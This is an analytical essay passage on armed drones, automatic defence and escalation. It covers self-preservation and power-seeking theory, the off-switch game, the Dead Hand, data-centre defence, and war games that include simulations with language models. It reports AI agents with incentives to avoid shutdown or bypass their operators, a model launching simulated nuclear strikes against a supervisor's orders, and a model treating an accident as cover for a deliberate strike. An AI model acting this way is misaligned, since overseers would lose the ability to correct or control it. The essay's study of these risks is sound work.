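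The strongest argument for arming uncrewed craft is that a navy that never responds to losing its drones may find that rivals take them whenever they like. A credible threat to shoot might prevent this without anyone firing. The same reasoning applies to arming Shaheds with missiles, which may well deter Ukrainian helicopter crews. But Russia and Ukraine are already killing each other's soldiers every day, so another dead pilot would not start a war. The 2002 encounter also took place in a conflict where both sides had been shooting for years. These cases therefore provide some evidence about whether an armed drone deters a pilot, but almost none about how a government at peace would react if one killed its sailors.

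Rivals could also respond by sending machines instead of people. If Iran had sent an uncrewed tug to collect the sail drone, an automatic gun would have sunk the tug without killing anyone, and both governments could still have treated the incident as a quarrel over equipment. The advice from Two Majors to hunt Ukrainian boats with drones is a step toward this. The danger is greatest while one side's machines can shoot and the other side still sends people to collect them.

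## Theory: why self-protection might arise and why it might escalate

Nobody has documented an uncrewed craft that decided on its own to fire in self-defence, so the case for expecting one rests on theory. Writers often treat two separate arguments as one. The self-preservation argument is that software pursuing a goal has a reason to keep its machine running, because a destroyed machine cannot achieve the goal. The escalation argument is that two opponents' defensive rules can trigger each other, so that a small incident grows before anyone can stop it. Either argument can hold without the other. Two guns that follow fixed rules can start a battle even though neither has a goal that surviving would serve, and a robot that has learned to protect itself may only ever run away.

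### A reason to stay in operation

In 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any efficient system with a goal, whatever the goal, would try to improve its own efficiency, guard the goal against changes, gather resources and avoid destruction. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomics, not from speculation about machine minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

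Suppose a guard robot earns one point for each day it watches a depot, and has ten days left. An object approaches, with a 10 per cent chance of being hostile and destroying the robot before it earns anything more. If the robot holds fire, it can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. If it fires, it survives and collects all ten, but nine times in ten it has shot at something harmless. If a wrong shot costs *c* points, firing pays when

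10 − 0.9*c* > 9, or *c* < 1.1

Nobody told the robot to value itself, and its survival matters only because it can't earn points once it stops operating. The result also depends heavily on details that an engineer might settle without considering whether they could lead the robot to shoot.

| Situation | Firing pays if a wrong shot costs less than |
|---|---|
| Ten days left | 1.1 points |
| 100 days left | 11.1 points |
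| One day left | 0.11 points |
| Ten days left, and the robot can retreat at the cost of half a day | 0.56 points |
| Ten days left, and a replacement takes over the next day and goes on earning | 0.11 points |

The robot is quickest to shoot at the start of a long mission, when it has the most points to lose. Engineers could remove most of this incentive by awarding points for all work done at the post, including a replacement robot's. They could also raise the penalty for a wrong shot. With a penalty of 100 points, the robot would fire only if it was at least 91 per cent sure that the object was hostile. But a correct shot still carries no penalty in this example, so a robot that was sure enough would kill six intruders to save ten points. Someone would have to set a penalty for those deaths as well.

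The robot doesn't need to do this arithmetic, because training in a simulator can lead to the same behaviour, as in the earlier example of the patrol boat. This can happen only if the simulator includes attackers and a gun that stops them.

### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the informal argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

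Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, or parked at post A, B or C. It maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever state has the highest reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and only six of them give the highest reward to being off. For the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown.

The general theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, with different states in the same arrangement, then the first set is optimal at least as often as the second when every reshuffling of the rewards among states counts equally. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying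 alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

The proof covers agents that act optimally, see the whole state of their world and care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't see everything in most real tasks and that even superhuman software is rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers try to specify good rewards. This matters a great deal because engineers who give a high reward for switching off on request are deliberately choosing one of the six cases.

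The theorem also falls well short of predicting that a robot will shoot to protect itself. It favours whatever keeps the robot running, which for the patrol boat might be speed, armour or a quiet anchorage. Shooting is the best way to survive only if it works better than these and has few drawbacks.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a reason to avoid destruction may also have a reason to stop its operators from turning it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would make a robot leave its off switch alone. In the model, the robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

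Suppose the patrol boat's software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the approaching craft is an attacker, in which case firing is worth +10 to the operator, and a 40 per cent chance that it is a fishing boat, in which case firing is worth −10. Firing at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the software first asks the operator, and she always judges correctly, she allows it to fire on attackers and switches it off for fishing boats, so asking is worth 6 on average. The software therefore does four points better by leaving her able to switch it off than by firing at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, asking is never worse than firing at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

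The software has less incentive to ask the operator if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats firing at once only if she errs less than 40 per cent of the time. If the software instead puts the probability that the craft is an attacker at 95 per cent, firing at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will bypass her if she errs more than 5 per cent of the time. The higher the software's estimate, the lower the error rate at which it bypasses her, even if the estimate is wrong.

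Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Their model of human error is milder than the one in the example above, because people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

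For a weapon, the bigger omission is that the game leaves out time limits and communication failures. When a missile is first seen at 1.5 km, waiting for the operator's answer amounts to not firing. If jamming cuts off the operator, the software needs a rule for what her silence means. An enemy could disarm a boat by jamming it if silence counted as refusal, but if silence counted as permission, the boat would in effect have no off switch.

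The result also requires the robot to aim at the operator's good and to treat her decision as evidence about it. A score that only counts hours of patrol provides for neither condition. Software trained on such a score has no reason to distinguish an enemy who wrecks the boat from a mechanic who switches it off, because the points stop in both cases.

### What the critics dispute

Bostrom infers that an agent will pursue what would be useful for it to have. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time that he values more and might well fail. Survival is always useful to the guard robot, but whether to shoot in order to survive depends on *c*.

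Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw. The agent would be equally likely to choose either of two acts, because for every set of desires that favours one act there is an equally likely set that favours the other. When there are more options, or a series of decisions, he finds that the agent will lean towards acts that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are and leave it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival as such, and suggests that a disruptive agent's survival may leave more to chance than its death.

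Gallow's argument overlaps with the theorem. The robot in the four-state case avoids shutdown because staying on leaves it three posts to choose from, and Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping choices open. He denies only that this is the same as a bias towards survival, and he grants that the two can coincide in a particular decision.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that the direction of the incentive follows from the premises about staying in operation and doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. But it concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly finds some truth in the thesis but limited predictive use, because without knowing an agent's goals, it is often unclear which option gives it more power. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power,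 and a patrol boat does not have that chance.

These disputes are about agents whose goals nobody knows. The guard robot is an easier case because engineers chose its scoring rule, and anyone with access to that rule can calculate when firing would raise the robot's score. A military can therefore find out whether a weapon has an incentive to protect itself by examining the scoring rule, without settling the general thesis.

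David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a different objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He points out that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that a request to shut down changes the situation. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares what people want may likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and an urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm.

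Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that fit its training, however differently those functions treat the new situation. He replies that a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, because it has learned something about theft.

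Thorstad, however, is arguing against the claim that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and resist shutdown while doing so. A patrol boat could fire too early at a fishing boat without doing anything so extreme. His examples also assume an agent with some grasp of theft, harm and other people's wishes. General AI models may well have this, but a controller trained on a single score probably does not, so his objections are least reassuring about the simplest learning systems.

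One proposed remedy is to train systems to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who rewarded software agents for collecting coins on a small grid. The agents learned to choose roughly at random between longer and shorter runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever run they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent can miss out on many coins, because it doesn't prefer a longer run however many extra coins that run offers. A guard robot trained this way would have no reason to shoot for its own survival, but it would also have no reason to move out of the way of a lorry.

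### Why present weapons hardly fit

The self-preservation argument implies that a machine would fire to protect itself only if it has a score or goal that builds up over time, and software that can link firing now to later gains, through planning or training. The machine must also control a weapon and have no easier way to survive.

Terminal guidance meets almost none of these conditions, since the software makes no estimate of the drone's future. An attack drone completes its task by exploding, so even a highly capable one would have reason to protect itself only until impact. The Phalanx gun follows criteria that people wrote and has no goal of its own that the ship's survival would serve.

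A boat whose controller learned from long simulated patrols could meet every condition, as could a general AI model that planned missions and had authority to fire. None of the weapons in service described so far clearly meets them all. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) observes that the critics have changed what proponents of the concern need to show by experiment, but have not removed the concern. Researchers have since run many such experiments on AI models, though not on weapons.

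### When two defensive rules meet

The escalation argument is older and was first made about human fear. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

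A simple calculation captures part of it. Suppose a government expects to lose *F* if it strikes first, *S* if its rival does, and nothing if neither does. If it sees a probability *q* that the rival is about to strike, waiting costs *qS* on average, so striking first looks better when

*q* > *F* / *S*

With *F* = 5 and *S* = 10, the government strikes once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent. If the rival acquires faster weapons that would make a surprise attack much worse, raising *S* to 25, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Michael Horowitz similarly argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a government that fears losing a war at machine speed may feel pressure to act early in a crisis. He also thought that commanders' wish to keep control of their weapons would limit how much they automate.

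Automatic weapons can produce a similar result without fear. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010. American share prices plunged within minutes that day, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another, and then largely recovered. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no comparable authority could suspend fighting between two navies.

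Suppose the uncrewed boats of two rival navies patrol the same strait. Each boat has a rule to fire on any craft that shoots at its flotilla or comes within a kilometre at high speed.

1. A boat from one navy turns sharply to avoid a buoy. A boat from the other classifies the turn as an attack and fires.
2. The first boat detects gunfire and shoots back.
3. Other boats on both sides register an attack on their flotillas and join in.
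4. A stray shell hits a crewed ship nearby, and its captain exercises the right of unit self-defence.

The captain knows that the other side has just wounded members of the crew, but doesn't know that a buoy set off the shooting. Every rule worked as intended, and every boat after the first was responding to real gunfire.

The length of such a chain depends on how many further automatic shots each shot provokes. If the average is 0.5, a false alarm leads to an expected total of two shots, including the first, and the exchange dies out. At 0.9, the expected total is ten. At one or more, nothing in the rules stops the exchange, and it may continue until the boats are out of range, out of ammunition or sunk. A rule that protects a whole flotilla raises the average because one shot can bring several boats into the fight. Networked defence, which the Pentagon exempted from senior review in 2023,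 could raise it in the same way.

### Rare mistakes and many encounters

Even with a low error rate, a mistaken shot becomes likely if the machines meet often enough. Suppose a boat's software raises a false alarm and fires in one encounter out of 1,000. The chance of at least one mistaken shot in *n* encounters is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A human check that stops nine false alarms in ten would reduce the rate of mistaken shots to one in 10,000 encounters.

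| Encounters | Chance of at least one wrong shot, software alone | With a human check that stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The check greatly reduces the risk of a wrong shot, but the risk returns to its original level if a navy relies on the check to justify ten times as many encounters. The assumption that the check stops nine in ten false alarms is also optimistic if the person sees little more than the software does, like the Patriot crews of 2003. A check that stopped only half the false alarms would leave a 39 per cent chance of a wrong shot in 1,000 encounters.

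The calculation treats encounters as independent, which they may not be. If every boat runs the same program, an unusual wave pattern or a new model of fishing boat could mislead all of them on the same day. For a given average error rate, a wrong shot would then be somewhat less likely in most weeks, but mistakes would be more likely to happen together. Several boats opening fire at once look much more like a planned attack than one does.

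A wrong shot doesn't by itself amount to a war, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how one could escalate into war. In its scenario, states guard their borders with tens of millions of drones and write "red lines" into the software. Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. One violation triggers a counterattack that crosses a deeper red line, which triggers a larger counterattack. Leaders can't back down without appearing weak, and the escalation continues until almost everybody is dead. The scenario is fictional. It illustrates a possibility and isn't evidence that anything of the kind is likely.

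The story does, however, show which rules are dangerous. Its drones answer each violation with a larger attack on the other side's territory. A gun that fires only at craft within a kilometre cannot do this, since it has no targets once the other boats have withdrawn or sunk. Defensive fire can become a war only if someone has written a rule that permits pursuit or retaliation, or if people decide to avenge the first exchange. In the strait example, people decide to escalate, as they would in most of the incidents that armed uncrewed craft could cause today.

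### Automatic defence as a steadying force

Automatic defence may also make a crisis safer. A government that fears losing its fleet or its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to use them first. If its defences can stop most of such an attack without waiting for orders, it can more safely take time to investigate an ambiguous warning. In the formula, defences that reduce the damage a surprise attack would do from 10 to 6 raise the threshold for striking first from 50 to 83 per cent. Uncrewed craft may also help, since their owner can lose several without losing any sailors.

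But the same defences may also protect a government that attacks first, by stopping its victim's retaliation. If they reduce *F* from 5 to 2 as well, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, lower than it was without defences. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with missile defence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among the agreements that grew out of efforts to remove weapons that made both sides less secure.

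Whether an automatic gun makes a crisis more stable therefore depends on what else it can protect. A fixed gun at a harbour reduces the damage from a surprise attack and is of little use to an attacker. A gun on a fast boat can either guard a harbour or escort a raid, so rivals who can't tell which it is for have to plan for the raid. The case for automatic defence is thus strongest for fixed, short-range weapons that shoot at missiles and drones. The argument from speed is also strongest for these weapons.

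### Data centres as targets

Both arguments bear on the defence of computing infrastructure. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, claim that states will not let a rival race to dominance through AI. They expect states to threaten sabotage, escalating from spying and covert interference to cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

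Fujimoto and Benz define arms control for military AI as a diplomatic framework and present MAIM as a prominent example. This is slightly odd, because MAIM's threat of sabotage requires no treaty or even a conversation. It does require each side to judge how close the other is to dominance, and their comparison with nuclear weapons suggests this would be difficult. Inspectors once used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside, but Fujimoto and Benz note that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. A government might sabotage a data centre because it had mistaken an ordinary training run for a bid for supremacy. That false alarm would have much larger consequences than the one over the buoy.

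MAIM makes it unclear whether states should defend their data centres, because the threat of attack deters only while the buildings are vulnerable. A state that surrounded its data centres with effective automatic guns and interceptors would weaken its rivals' threat, and they might then attack before the defences were ready or turn to sabotage that guns cannot stop. A purely defensive gun at a data centre could therefore be as provocative as a missile shield. But a state that left its data centres undefended would be trusting rivals not to attack them for other reasons. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, for example, took place during an ordinary war, and nobody has suggested that they were meant to stop a bid for AI dominance.

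Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would not kill people in a city. This would make automatic defence easier in one respect, since few harmless aircraft fly over an empty desert. The guns would also have fewer people to protect, or none if the operators worked elsewhere, although the equipment might be worth more to its owner than a warship.

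The self-preservation argument would apply directly if an AI system running in the data centre also controlled the guns. An attack on the building or its power supply would end the system's task, but so would an engineer cutting the power for repairs, and a system with a badly chosen goal might treat the engineer like an attacker. There is no public evidence that anyone has connected a general AI model to a data centre's defences. An ordinary automatic gun following a rule written by an officer would create nearly the same risk of escalation, because rivals under fire could not tell whether a learned goal or a written rule had caused the shots, and the difference would hardly affect their response.

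Critch and Tsimerman imagine a related incident at a private robotics company. When foreign spy drones approach its facilities, the company destroys them and then attacks drone bases abroad without its own government's authority. The escalation is important because the counterattack goes beyond protecting the site and commits a country to a fight that its government did not choose.

### Perimeter

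The Soviet Union built the best-known system for automatic retaliation. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Its purpose was to make sure that Soviet missiles would be launched even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes roughly how it was supposed to work:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system, which otherwise stays dormant.
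2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the high command still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to launch, command rockets fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

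Soviet planners also considered a version with no crew in the bunker, but according to Hoffman they rejected it. Other accounts differ about how much the system could do by itself.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later argued that the system made a hasty war less likely. A leader with ten minutes to judge a doubtful radar warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. His argument is plausible, though nobody can show that Perimeter ever calmed a crisis.

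Perimeter is a better design than its nickname suggests because it differs from the patrol boats in two ways. It stays dormant in peacetime, while the boats' rules apply all day, and it requires several signals at once. If three independent signals each gave a false reading once in 100 checks, all three would be wrong together only once in a million. Real signals are not fully independent, since a single disaster could shake the ground and cut the telephone lines, so there is good reason to keep the officers in the bunker. A gun at a data centre could also stay off until a crisis and fire only when radar, cameras and an unanswered radio challenge all indicated an attack. But there would be less time to decide than Perimeter's crew would have had, because the attackers would arrive within seconds or minutes.

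Moscow kept Perimeter secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders, but it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. The firing rule of an automatic gun is just as hard for outsiders to see, because satellites that can count the guns around a data centre cannot read their software. A government that wanted such guns to stabilise a crisis would have to tell its rivals what would set them off, and the rivals would then know exactly how close they could come without being fired on.

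## War games and simulated crises

Once an automatic gun has fired, people usually decide whether the fighting spreads. Governments seldom face that decision, so researchers ask military staff, and more recently AI models, to act out an invented crisis. These war games can show what the players consider and which details change their minds. They can't predict a real crisis, because nobody dies when a game goes badly and players may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

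### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such a difference.

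Twenty-eight people with military experience played the war game in seven randomly assigned teams. Each team acted as the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia is in a territorial dispute with an American ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

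| What the teams proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| A need to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

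The drone teams proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. But most of these teams worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia did it again. When a crew was lost instead, two teams wanted to hit military facilities to weaken Katunia's air defences, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

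The sample was only seven teams, but all three that lost a crewed plane proposed strikes, and none of the other four did. If three of the seven would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, the chance of random assignment giving the crewed plane to exactly those three would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

In the games, losing the crewed plane also meant losing its crew, so the effect of the deaths could not be separated from the effect of losing a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived. The planes in the games also differed in price, at about $4 million for a Predator and $17 million for an MC-12, but the teams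 that lost a crew didn't mention money.

No team played Katunia, so nobody could respond to the American moves. The players were also military staff, but elected leaders often make the final decision and may care more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could wear down a government's restraint. In another war game, he also found that a country may be more willing to shoot down drones if it expects no retaliation.

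In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to grow. According to the Pardee School's report of a talk he gave, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, he calls the greater willingness to start a confrontation a moral hazard. The increase in conflicts could cancel out or even outweigh the lower risk of escalation. If drones made incidents five times as common and each one a quarter as likely to escalate, the number of escalating incidents would rise by 25 per cent.

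The drone in the game was unarmed, and its owners stayed calm because no Americans died. If it had fired back and killed four Katunians, Katunian planners would have faced much the same situation as the three teams that proposed strikes. The result is therefore reassuring only about uncrewed craft that do not fire back.

### When the machines also decide

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study by the American research institute RAND, examined machines that make their own decisions and included a war game. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, as the flash-war argument predicts.

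The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because a commander can look firm in a crisis by giving up the veto just when a false alarm would do the most harm. The rival may not even notice the signal, because it can't see a software setting.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an attacker better than uncrewed ones. This fits the mild response to a lost drone, since an attacker who expects only a protest has less reason to hold back. But the game suggested that other countries may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment, so an ally could feel as safe as before even if its enemy felt less deterred.

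RAND lists among the study's implications that different mixes of people and machines could change how a conflict escalates. It matters whether a person or a program decides to fire, and whether the craft in danger has a crew. The risk is greatest when software decides to fire at a craft with people aboard, as in the example of the armed sail drone.

A war game is weak evidence about how fast real machines would escalate, because its organisers have to assume how the machines would behave when provoked. To isolate the effect of speed, they would need to rerun the same crisis with slower machines and compare the results. RAND recommends games with more scenarios.

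Another RAND team adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020). The team wanted to know how the vehicles would perform in a battle between two companies (units of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers each). The game begins with the battle already under way, so it can't show whether the vehicles would start a battle.

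### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times at little cost by using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in place of people. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences.

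According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five models showed statistically significant early escalation, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear moves were rare but occurred with most models.

Those models are now obsolete, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour when they tested 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This differs from giving bad advice, because a leader can ignore advice but may be unable to undo an action.

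Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly susceptible to the framing of the scenario. The models also failed to account properly for differences between opponents. Sensitivity to framing is a problem for every study of this kind, because rewriting a paragraph of the briefing may change the result as much as changing the model.

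### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army. In every turn:

1. Each model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
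2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces an intention and separately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The program reveals both actions together and shifts territory towards the side that chose the more escalatory one.
5. If an action is at a nuclear level, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program raises it by one to three steps. Only the side that suffers this accident learns that it was one.

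The actions come from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw descriptions of them, while Payne used hidden numbers to calculate the results. Some of the steps are:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Recall the ambassador | 10 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | 125 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
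| Several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 |
| Threaten major cities and demand surrender | 850 |
| Final nuclear warning | 950 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

These values affect how alarming the results look. An announcement about nuclear weapons scores higher than an all-out conventional war, and a threat to cities scores higher than several real nuclear strikes. Averages can also mislead. Nine turns of recalling ambassadors and one turn of full nuclear attack average 109, which is about the score for a conventional war, even though no conventional war took place.

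Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. But he counts any choice of 450 or more as use, which includes the threats at 850 and 950. He also mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold, so the 95 per cent may include games in which no nuclear weapon went off.

The models' results changed greatly when the scenario had a deadline:

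| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves. The median value of GPT-5.2's highest action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Testing the model only in crises without a deadline would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

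Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lower levels of escalation, 725 and 950, and the program's accidents raised both to 1,000, the level for full nuclear war. As in the earlier example of the boat and the buoy, the other side saw an attack and couldn't tell that it was a mistake. The side that had the accident could also take advantage of it. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move it was about to make.

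### How the rules favour escalation

Payne finds it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The scoring makes this less puzzling. A side that concedes loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. Nuclear strikes wear down both armies, but dead civilians don't count against the winner. The models saw the territorial balance as they played, so they had plenty of opportunity to notice which moves gained territory.

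Some briefings make restraint look foolish. In the First Strike scenario, each side reads that its opponent may launch within hours, that whoever hesitates "faces total annihilation", and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Under the earlier formula for striking first, this makes an attack seem very likely and waiting for it extremely damaging, so striking was the obvious response to the briefing. Two of the three full nuclear wars came from this scenario.

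The deadline results have a similar weakness, because Payne never ran the same crisis both with and without a deadline. He acknowledges that he therefore can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The deadline games include those in which a side faces annihilation or the overthrow of its government, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the stakes as much as to the time limit.

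The descriptions of the leaders may also have shaped how the models played. Beta's leader is "unpredictable" and has a high tolerance for risk. Payne quotes a passage to show how Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy, but his footnote attributes it to Claude, playing Beta. This suggests that at least some of the bravado came from the role.

Payne has a good reply to the charge that the script determined everything. Each model played both countries and behaved similarly as either one. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going above 125, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns. The models clearly differ, but comparing them can't show how much the rules led all of them to escalate.

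Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders would have been responsible for real deaths. Officers playing for territory on a screen might use nuclear weapons too, so it would help to compare the models with people playing the same game. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. His code is public, so other researchers could rerun the crises with current models and with a rule that doesn't reward the more escalatory side.

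### What people and models did differently

The human players in the drone games tried to keep their responses small. Even teams that had lost a crew looked for targets that would limit Katunian casualties. The models in the nuclear crises rarely backed down. When one took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Much of this contrast may come from the games themselves. The officers wrote one plan in half an hour and had no opponent, while the models competed for territory over as many as 40 turns. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is fairer because it set models against experts in a similar crisis. It found a similar difference, but the models it tested are old. Payne also did not vary whether an attack destroyed a machine or killed a crew. Researchers could easily give current models the two versions of Lin-Greenberg's scenario and see whether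 they also respond less forcefully to the loss of a drone.

The human games are more consistent than they first appear. Losing a machine calmed people who had half an hour to think, while in RAND's game the machines reacted fast enough to cause escalation that nobody intended. Uncrewed forces could therefore calm a crisis if people decide how to respond, but could make it worse if the machines respond first. The deadlines in the nuclear crises don't test this, because they limit the number of turns, and a model can still consider its last move at length.

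### Advice to a leader and software in a gun

A language model that advises a leader takes a description of a crisis and produces a recommendation, which the leader usually has minutes or hours to question or reject. The software in an automatic gun may classify an object and fire within seconds. It can't offer a concession, bluff or choose a nuclear strike, and it isn't given a written briefing, so alarming wording can't affect what it does.

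Autonomous guns and AI advisers need different tests. Engineers can test a patrol boat's gun by replaying thousands of recorded approaches and counting how often it would have fired on a fishing boat. To test an adviser, they would have to change the deadline, the stakes and the description of the opponent, and see whether the advice changes more than it should. A high rate of nuclear use in a simulated crisis can't show how often the gun would fire by mistake, nor can the gun's reliability show that the adviser is cautious.

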